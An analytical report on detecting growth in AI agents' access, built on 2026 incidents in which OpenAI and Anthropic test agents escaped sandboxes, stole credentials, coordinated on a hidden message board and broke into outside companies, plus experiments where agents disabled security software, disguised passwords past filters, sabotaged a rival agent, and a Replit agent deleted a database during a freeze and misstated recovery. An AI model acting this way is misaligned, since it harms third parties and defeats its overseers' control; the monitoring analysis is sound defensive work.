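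Enforcement can also fail. Rashidi confirmed four security flaws, since fixed, in coding agents or the software they run on, including two in Claude Code. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents on the target list. The access-control systems in Rashidi's review also assume that whoever writes the policy does so honestly, and none of them deals with mistakes in the policy. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges that the component that issues credentials can account only for access it has issued, not for a token that a tool has kept.

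An alarm that relies on permission records can miss any access those records don't list. It is more likely to catch that access if it works from the agent's trajectory, because a command that succeeds on a forbidden system shows that the agent has access, whatever the records list. Such a gain is also stronger evidence of a problem in a company that enforces its limits. An agent that takes freely available administrator rights may just be taking a shortcut. But if the build server is supposed to refuse those rights, either the policy or the software has failed, and the company needs to find out which, whatever the agent was trying to do.

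## The agent intrusions of 2026: what access was gained, and how long before the harm

In 2026, limits on agents' access failed in several incidents. In the most serious, agents OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts, which make it possible to check whether the agents gained access long enough before the harm for anyone to act.

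### From a package server to Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. Some of the tasks appear impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they were searching for the answers online. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research carried out an outside review. The resulting METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents sought access to pass the test.

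OpenAI's list of events gives times for most of the gains. The table compares those times with 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained secrets, including working credentials, from one of Hugging Face's production systems.

| Time (UTC) | Access gained | Time before the first production secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | The internet, through the package server | 45 days 10 hours |
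| 26 June, 20:15 | Administrator credentials on the package server | 14 days 8 hours |
| 8 July, 00:06 | The internet again, after OpenAI rebuilt the server | 3 days 5 hours |
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which were exposed online | 19 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The first Hugging Face production secrets | |
| 12 July, around midnight | Administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face machines | 19 hours after |

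METR counts two working user credentials but reports the same discovery time. OpenAI also lists 4 June as the date of the first request through the package server to an arbitrary destination. Counting from that date would shorten the longest lead time to about 36 days.

The baseline is unusually easy to set here because the agents needed only their assigned targets and some software packages. Every gain in the table went beyond that. Only a baseline drawn from similar past runs might have been wrong, because by July those runs would have included agents that had already used the internet.

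The two longest lead times are less useful because the access gained in May and June was not a step in the July break-in. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the package server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to become administrators. The July agents found a different way out. OpenAI also has no evidence that agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May was connected to the later intrusion. The earlier gains did show that the environment could leak and that these agents would take advantage of it. The sequence that led to the July break-in began on 8 July, so its lead time was about three days.

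Even this figure depends on what counts as the harm. On 9 July, 32 hours after regaining internet access, agents ran commands on a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud service. If only the copying of Hugging Face's private source code counts, the harm came on 13 July, five days after the agents regained access. OpenAI itself was harmed earlier, when the agents' activity knocked out the package server late on 4 July, eight days after they took administrator credentials.

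On any of these definitions, OpenAI had more than a day between the July internet access and the harm. That was enough time for a person to review an alarm and stop the runs, so the worry that an agent might use a key seconds after reading it did not apply to the group as a whole.

Hugging Face had less time. The agents posted the first of Hugging Face's production secrets to a shared message board within half an hour of getting them. According to OpenAI, they later went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to administrator and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. METR dates the final lockout to 13 July. The contrast fits NIST's old observation that targets rarely see a precursor, since the earliest gains were on OpenAI's systems, where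 Hugging Face could not observe them.

Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the attack's 17,600 actions failed. A monitor that counted attempts would have recorded thousands of events, while one that counted only gains in access would probably have recorded far fewer.

### The alerts

OpenAI had signs of trouble before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on the package server and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the day after agents took administrator credentials, a security tool reported a port sweep, in which a machine tries many connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two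 days later, agents were running their own commands on the server.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. After the outage, investigators found an unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made, and OpenAI replaced the server. But leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The first new run in METR's data began at about 21:00 that day, and an agent reached the internet three hours later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

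A direct measure of access might have changed the decision on 27 June. A port sweep shows that an agent is looking for access, which may seem normal in a test of hacking skills. But by then, agents had created two administrator accounts on a server where their shared credential should only have let them read packages. A report of those accounts would have been harder to dismiss.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual identity-related activity by accounts linked to the package server, and this alert finally led OpenAI to the intrusion. It came eight days too late to prevent the harm to Hugging Face, but before some of the agents' largest gains on OpenAI's own systems. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a company store. At 15:59, they gained full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than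 five and a half hours after the alert and too late to prevent either gain.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the page would have come before the agents found the 14 user credentials. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams it pages can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On that schedule, even 19 hours would be more than enough time to pause it.

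OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight and did not publish how often the same monitoring raises false alarms. The monitoring covers the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, so the estimate doesn't show how well a measure of access would work by itself.

### Access shared between runs

The lead times in the table are for a group of agents, and no single agent made all of those gains. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to be isolated from the rest. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board on the package server, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

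Sharing findings let an agent start from what others had already found. One agent found the user credentials on 10 July and posted them to the agents' shared board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained the first production secrets. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A third agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's machines, and it later coordinated many of the others.

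The lead time could therefore be very short for an agent that joined late. It might work on its own task for hours, then read the board and join the attack soon afterwards. A monitor that examined only that agent's run would record one sudden gain in access with little warning, although the same access had been spreading through other runs since the day before.

A company could avoid this problem by computing one option set for the whole group, extending the approach suggested for an agent that builds a helper. These agents had not started one another, so the company would have to define the group by the systems its members could all write to. By that rule, all agents that could use the package server belonged to one group, and a credential that any of them posted there became available to the rest.

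Runs can share access even if they never overlap. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, including a stolen signing key, and used it to become administrators again. A monitor that reset with each run would have missed the earlier theft. For the new agents, the key was part of the environment from the start and so counted as latent access.

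The agents may also have retained behaviour learned in training. While the first message board and the unintended internet access existed, OpenAI was training the research model that drove most of the attack. Replacing the server erased the messages, but agents running this model set up a new board on 8 July by a different method. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found more serious unauthorised communication between agents, as well as the rise in out-of-bounds probing. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

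These trends might have given OpenAI an earlier warning than any gain in access in July. But they measure how readily a model looks for access, not how much access it has. OpenAI also found them only when it reviewed old records after the incident. To use them as a warning, a company would have to track them during training and decide in advance what increase should make it stop.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

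On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its later assessment added a fourth, from January, but left out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. In all four, a model was taking a capture-the-flag test, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In each run, a single agent worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

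Anthropic numbers the agents' actions, so lead time can be measured in actions. Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881, using credentials it found in the test environment. Within about 40 more actions it decided to publish a malicious software package, but it then spent most of the run trying to open an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It published the package sometime after action 1,395, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems, at a security company, exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database by about action 1,560.

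The first excess access therefore came at least 1,365 actions before the package was public. If the actions were evenly spaced, that would be between 7 and 25 hours. The next gain gave much less warning, because the model obtained the security company's credentials and used them within about a hundred actions.

An internal research model worked on its assigned target until the test environment shut the target down. At action 486 the model found the target gone and looked for it elsewhere, and from action 772 it broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to real organisations. It stopped at action 1,238, when it recognised a real company's name. The 286 actions between finding the target gone and breaking into the first neighbouring system would have been a good time to step in. When Anthropic replayed the run with an added option to end the task without penalty, the model always took that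 option within four turns of finding the target gone.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a harder case for the warning sign because its sandbox had a direct internet connection from the start. In four runs, it attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Since it already had internet access, a measure of the access it actually had would have risen only when it entered the company's systems, and by then the harm had begun.

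The operators had mistakenly declared that the agent had no internet access from the sandbox, so its first successful connection to an outside address would have contradicted the declared baseline, even though the agent had gained no new access. A monitor could treat any such contradiction as an expansion of access. This rule would cover all four of Anthropic's incidents, including the least studied one, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

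Nobody noticed the incidents as they happened. Anthropic found the first three in July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it could reach at the time had not detected anything.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it has studied in depth. The monitors that block actions live caught them reliably. Another set, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed Mythos 5 because the model kept describing the internet as a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. A record of connections to real outside addresses doesn't depend on what the model writes about them, which is probably the best argument in these cases for measuring access directly. The failure is also a reason for some caution about OpenAI's estimate, which relies partly on reading agents' reasoning.

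### Office agents in a simulated company

All of these agents were taking hacking tests, so it may not be surprising that they hacked. Irregular, the evaluation company that ran the environments in Anthropic's incidents, has also tested agents on ordinary office jobs. It built a simulated company network and ran standard models in it, with instructions that did not mention security or hacking.

In the first scenario, a lead agent asked an analyst agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. The wiki denied access, but the lead agent kept pressing until the analyst gave itself administrator access to the wiki and read the document.

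The second involved an agent that looked after a backup server. Someone asked it to download a file that turned out to be malware, and the server's security software blocked the download. The agent tried to turn off the security software but lacked the privileges. It then found an administrator password in a local file, used it to raise its own privileges, turned off the security software and completed the download.

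In both scenarios the agent gained access before it did any damage, as an early warning requires, but only a step or two earlier. The backup agent then had only to switch off the protection and repeat the download, and the analyst had only to open the document. Irregular does not give timings, but an agent could take steps like these within a minute or so, which is probably too fast for a human reviewer.

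In the third scenario, two agents were drafting social media posts from technical documents that contained passwords, and a malicious user asked for a post that included the passwords. When a filter blocked the first draft, the agents disguised a password so that the filter no longer recognised it. They had the password from the start, so their option set would not have grown in any way that mattered.

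Irregular says that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but gives no figure. Its experiments therefore show that ordinary work can lead to such gains, but not how often it does.

In most of these cases, something blocked the task before the agent took extra access. The wiki refused a request, the backup server stopped a download, and the research model lost its target. The same pattern appears in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests and in the OpenAI incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

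Treating a blocked task as a warning sign could therefore extend the lead time, especially in cases like Irregular's, where the agent gains access late. It would be a weak sign on its own, since agents run into errors all the time. But an operator could use it to decide which runs to watch more closely, or could give blocked agents an acceptable way to stop.

### The missing harmless runs

All the real incidents were discovered because something went wrong. An investigator who starts from a harm can nearly always find an earlier gain in access, and can choose how far back to look. OpenAI's list of events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server. Counting from that date would give a lead time of almost 82 days, but nobody would have stopped a test for that reason alone.

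To judge the warning sign, we need to know how often agents made similar gains and did no harm. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the incident but did not publish that count. There were certainly some harmless cases, such as the agent that took root access to change the time on a post.

Anthropic comes closer to giving a denominator. Its first review covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet, and six of them caused harm, or about one in 23,500. The review missed some transcripts, including the fourth incident, but a later scan of 481 million found nothing else as severe. The low rate suggests that the possibility of getting online is a weak predictor of whether a run will end badly. Fewer runs must have actually gone online, however, so the risk among those was correspondingly higher.

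METR's counts give a rough likelihood ratio for one gain, finding the message board. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" of agents means 20,000, about 19,300 did not. All of the attackers had used the board, compared with about 500 (2.6%) of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 39, far above the 1.5 in the earlier example of agents that all want access. It would be higher if there were more than 20,000 agents.

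This number is probably too favourable. METR looked for attackers only among agents that had used the board, so any agent that attacked without it would be missing from the count. The runs were also far from independent, because hundreds of agents joined the attack after reading about the same discovery. If the agent that found the user credentials had stopped a day earlier, most of the 1,200 might have kept exchanging notes on how to cheat on their tests, and the same gain in access would have looked like a false alarm.

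## False alarms on legitimate work

Agents routinely gain access while doing ordinary jobs. An agent that updates a company's website may log in to the site, install software packages, connect to the database and start a second agent to run the tests. Each step gives the agent more options, and an intruder takes the same steps. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a package server that they needed for their assigned work.

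### How closely ordinary steps resemble misuse

Claude Code can ask the user to approve each command or file change. In its auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which steps the classifier should allow or block. The table builds on those rules and lists steps roughly from least to most like misuse.

| Step | In ordinary work | In misuse | What separates them |
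|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Uses the account assigned for the job | Uses somebody else's account | Whose account it is |
| Installing a package | Installs one the project already lists | Installs one that runs an attacker's code | The project's list |
| Starting a helper agent | Hands over part of the task | Hands over work the user never requested | The user's original request |
| Opening a connection | Downloads test data | Sends private code to an outside site | The destination and the content |
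| Requesting a role | Asks for the rights a subtask needs | Asks for much wider rights | The size of the role compared with the request |
| Using a credential found on the way | Uses the staging token | Uses the production key | Often only what the user would have allowed |

A simple list is enough for the first two steps, and auto mode's default exceptions cover both standard logins and packages the project already declares. Helper agents are harder to check. Inside the helper, the lead agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the lead agent hands it over, then reviews all of the helper's actions before the results go back.

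Access roles often bundle many rights. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch. It would be harder to catch if the smallest available role were only slightly too broad.

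Credentials an agent comes across are the hardest case. The classifier's rules block an agent that meets a login error and starts searching settings files for other tokens, because those tokens may belong to a different task. The build-repair agent does something similar when it takes the staging token from the build settings. Whether an alarm at that point is false depends on the baseline. Auto mode allows all file reads without a check, so it could stop the agent only when the agent used the token, after its access had already grown.

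### The arithmetic of rare harm

When harm is rare, even an accurate alarm is usually wrong. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(harm | alarm) = P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) / [P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) + P(no harm) × P(alarm | no harm)]

Suppose 1 run in 100,000 is harmful, and an alarm catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10 million runs, 100 are harmful and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off in about 100,000 harmless runs, so only about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real.

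Catching all 100 harmful runs would hardly change this, since only 1 alarm in 1,000 would then be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.1%, about 1 alarm in 106 is real. For half of all alarms to be real, only about one harmless run in 105,000 could set off an alarm.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

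Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate half of all alarms being false, and thought even this was generous. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts were false.

Alarms can be worth reviewing even when few of them are real. If a harmful run would cost $2 million, as in the earlier example of the deleted production database, and a review always prevents the loss, reviewing an alarm saves about $1,900 on average, which is well worth ten minutes. But the reviewer has to stay attentive through about a thousand false alarms to catch the real one.

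### A scan of 481 million transcripts

After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

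The first stage flagged 1.9% of the transcripts. Seven of the 9.2 million flags, or about one in 1.3 million, belonged to an incident, compared with one in 69 million among all transcripts. A flag therefore made an incident about 52 times more likely. That is a respectable likelihood ratio, but incidents are so rare that almost all flags were still false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately made the first filter wide, and a web address is a much weaker sign than a gain in access. The transcripts also included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Some of the other flagged runs may have involved smaller unauthorised gains, since the company reports only that it found nothing of similar or worse severity. A good measure of access would therefore probably produce a higher share than one in 1.3 million.

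A wide filter creates a lot of review work. At one minute per flag, one person would need about 77 working years to review 9.2 million flags, so only an automatic second stage was practical. A narrower search leaves less to review, but the company's first one missed one of the four incidents. The wide filter may also have missed something, because Claude reviewed only what the filter flagged.

Checking only a sample of calls also reduces the load. According to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents. Checking a random quarter of the calls would cut false alarms by about three quarters, but it would also miss about three quarters of the calls that matter.

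### A second check on each flag

Auto mode also uses two stages, but it applies them before each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers "block", it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted.

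| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are overeager. The first check alone would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 850 other calls, so 1% of its flags would be right. Both checks together would catch about eight and wrongly flag 40, so 17% would be right. Missing one more overeager call to avoid 810 false alarms seems worthwhile, unless that call does serious damage, such as deleting a database.

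The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds low, but it applies to each call, and an agent can make hundreds of calls in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 calls is:

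1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

To lower the false alarm rate to the 1% per run assumed in the earlier example, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one call in 20,000, which is one-eightieth of the rate it achieved.

False alarms are probably not independent. A classifier that wrongly flags a project's usual release command is likely to flag it every time, so some runs will have several false alarms and more than 45% will have none. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto over roughly three months included a block, correct or not.

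The disruption from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach, so a mistake usually leads to one retry. The user becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor, now used in the company's own tests, that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, such a monitor would wrongly end more than half of all 200-call runs.

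### Requests that leave the scope unstated

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests of this ambiguous kind. In one, the user mentioned that a stale computing job "could use attention", on a system that also held other people's jobs with similar names. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the safe actions and allowed 81.0% of the unsafe ones, far higher error rates than the classifier had on employees' everyday work.

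Part of the reason is that auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent often edited the list of files directly, which had the same effect. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones and missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues had deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they point out that their results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's figures.

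*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests newer versions of three products on the same requests. The table adds a likelihood ratio for each product, treating a block as the sign that an action was outside what the user authorized.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | Likelihood ratio |
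|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% | 1.3 |
| Codex | 7% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% | 0.7 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On these requests, a block was almost no evidence that the agent had overstepped.

The checkers mostly lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files that belonged to a particular person and project. On the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of authorised actions wrongly blocked fell to 2% or 3%. The likelihood ratios rose above 20. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences included, they attempted nothing out of scope in 384 runs.

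Stronger models did not reliably help. Replacing Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the new model wrongly blocked 134, up from 23 with the original checker.

Stating the scope is the most promising of these remedies because it reduces both kinds of error. Its main drawback is that someone has to write the scope down. Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. Busy engineers will often write incomplete or incorrect ones, which the study did not test.

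*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) also found, on synthetic cases, that explicit rules improved detection and usually reduced false alarms. It advises builders to count interruptions per action instead of false alarms per rule. If each of a monitor's 20 rules wrongly flags one action in 1,000, the monitor could interrupt nearly 2% of actions.

General information about a company's systems helps too. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode lets companies list their trusted code repositories, storage and web domains, and the classifier treats any other destination as a possible leak. The list causes false alarms if it is too short and lets leaks through if it is too long. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public, and its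 miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Context can also lead a classifier to allow too much. When Anthropic ran the auto-mode classifier on records of three of its incidents, it would have blocked 66% of the actions in one and 55% in another, but only 7% in the third, which involved an internal research model. That run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the classifier's instructions exempted intended activity in such exercises. The exemption probably prevented many false alarms, but it would also have allowed most of the actions in a real break-in.

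### Weighting by what is at stake

A company might accept more false alarms for its customer database than for a test server. In Ji and colleagues' tests, half the requests involved high-impact systems such as production. On those requests, auto mode's classifier missed a smaller share of unsafe actions (74.7%, down from 88.1%) but wrongly blocked a larger share of safe ones (34.8%, up from 9.2%). It blocked safe actions at a higher rate than unsafe ones, so the extra strictness did little to help it distinguish the two. The mix of tasks may explain some of this.

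Weighting can also let through actions that a checker has rated as poorly authorised. Codex rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In nearly every approval, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

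Reducing false alarms can shorten an access alarm's lead time. If the build-repair alarm gives weight only to customer data, it doesn't go off until the agent reads the production key, after the agent has already taken administrator rights. An operator can avoid this delay by using a permission graph to weight each gain by what it leads to, but the alarm then goes off in every job that legitimately needs administrator rights.

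### Asking the user

Asking the user may settle an uncertain case, since they know what they meant, but people pay less attention the more often a program asks. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous.

The company therefore ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it changed one harmless prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

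This decline is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings that are nearly always false. The figures may exaggerate it, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code to lose and may have been less careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits an automatic classifier better than ambiguous requests do, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison. Still, the gap is so large that these faults would have to be very serious to reverse it.

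Records of real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so differences in their tasks or habits could explain some of the gap.

Fatigue greatly reduces the value of an alarm. In the earlier example, each alarm saved $1,900 on average if the reviewer always caught the harmful run. A reviewer who caught only 5% of harmful runs would save about $95 per alarm, and a careful review might cost more than that. Axelsson also mentions old advice for intruders to try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are less likely to react. Similarly, someone attacking a company through its agents might choose a time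 when ordinary work is already causing many alarms.

Experts dismiss correct warnings too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected accurate flags on faulty training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. New tasks were arriving faster than its systems could vet them, though Anthropic doesn't specifically blame fatigue.

Operators may also turn off an alarm that sounds too often. Anthropic doesn't use auto mode's classifier, or a separate one for hacking, in its cybersecurity tests because both flag so much of the legitimate work. The hacking classifier would have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents, including many before the model reached the internet.

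Asking also takes time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, notes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. If 50 agents each make 200 calls and the false-alarm rate is 0.4%, a person would have 40 unnecessary questions to answer. Each agent that asked would wait for a reply, and one running overnight might wait until morning.

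People seem to review an agent's requests better when they are asked fewer, larger questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. So an operator could ask once, at the start, which systems a job may use. The answer would also give checkers the statement of scope they lacked in Yang and colleagues' tests, although it couldn't cover needs that emerge later.

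### Access that expires

Both people and classifiers miss things, and Anthropic puts more engineering effort into limiting what its agents can reach than into supervising each action. One such limit is temporary access, which reduces the damage that can follow a missed or wrongly dismissed alarm, though it doesn't make alarms more accurate. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to customer data or to the files that make up its models.

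Access that expires can cause delays and extra false alarms. If an eight-hour job uses a token that lasts for one hour, the agent needs seven renewals. A monitor that treats each renewal as a new gain will raise eight alarms where a permanent token would have caused one, and the job will stop if nobody approves a renewal in time. Counting a renewal as existing access avoids the extra alarms, and approving renewals automatically avoids the delay. But automatic renewal extends the access for the whole job, so the time limit offers protection only after the job ends.

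The time limit also has to be much shorter than the time an agent needs to do harm. An agent can copy a database many times in an hour, but a limit of a few seconds would interrupt almost any real task.

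## Harm that comes without a visible growth in access

Monitoring an agent's access for growth can waste people's time with false alarms, and it can also miss harm altogether. The case for this warning sign depends on two assumptions, that serious harm usually requires access the agent did not start with and that an observer can measure the gain from records. Both have failed in real incidents and in experiments, for several reasons.

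### Deleting data the agent could already change

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to production systems. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it.

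The freeze evidently withdrew the agent's authorisation but not its access, since the deletion worked. Nothing in the published account suggests that the agent gained any access before the deletion, so a measure of growth would have stayed flat. A count of all the excess access an agent holds, including what it started with, would have risen when the freeze began, because the agent's access to production then became excess. Lemkin would have learned from this count that the freeze was only an instruction, but not that the agent was about to ignore it.

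Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with several changes, including automatic separation of development and production databases. An agent working on the development database now has to gain access to production before it can delete anything there, and an access alarm could detect that gain.

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested how much agents' behaviour can vary while their permissions stay the same. Two agents running the same model each prepared a software release on shared machines. Each agent's assignment covered only its own release, but the system also let it cancel or restart the other agent's jobs. Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on its own result or on how far it beat the other agent, whether the prompt listed interfering as a possible action, and whether the prompt stated what interfering would achieve. The table gives the number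 of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered when the prompt listed the action.

| Reward depends on | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Lead over the other agent | no | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Lead over the other agent | yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent interfered when the prompt did not list the action, although the tool for it was always available. When the prompt did list it, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in every run, with no change in what it was able to do. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across this setting and a second one. They mostly cited harm or unfairness to the other agent as their reason, and much less often the limits of their assignment, so they might still overstep when they see no victim.

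In the second setting, two agents each had to resolve a security incident and competed for a shared slot. Kanchi added a program that blocked every action on the other agent's incident. The number of runs in which the other agent missed its deadline fell from 15 of 40 to none with Sonnet 4.5, and from 14 to none with DeepSeek. But an agent could still delay the other by overstating the severity of its own incident, which it was allowed to edit. Agents did this in a few runs, and in one of them, where a second model, rather than the program, was checking actions, the other agent missed its deadline as a result. The harm was minor, but measuring which systems an agent can use would not detect it.

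### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access in some of its hacking tests to see what they could do under a real attacker's conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 such runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

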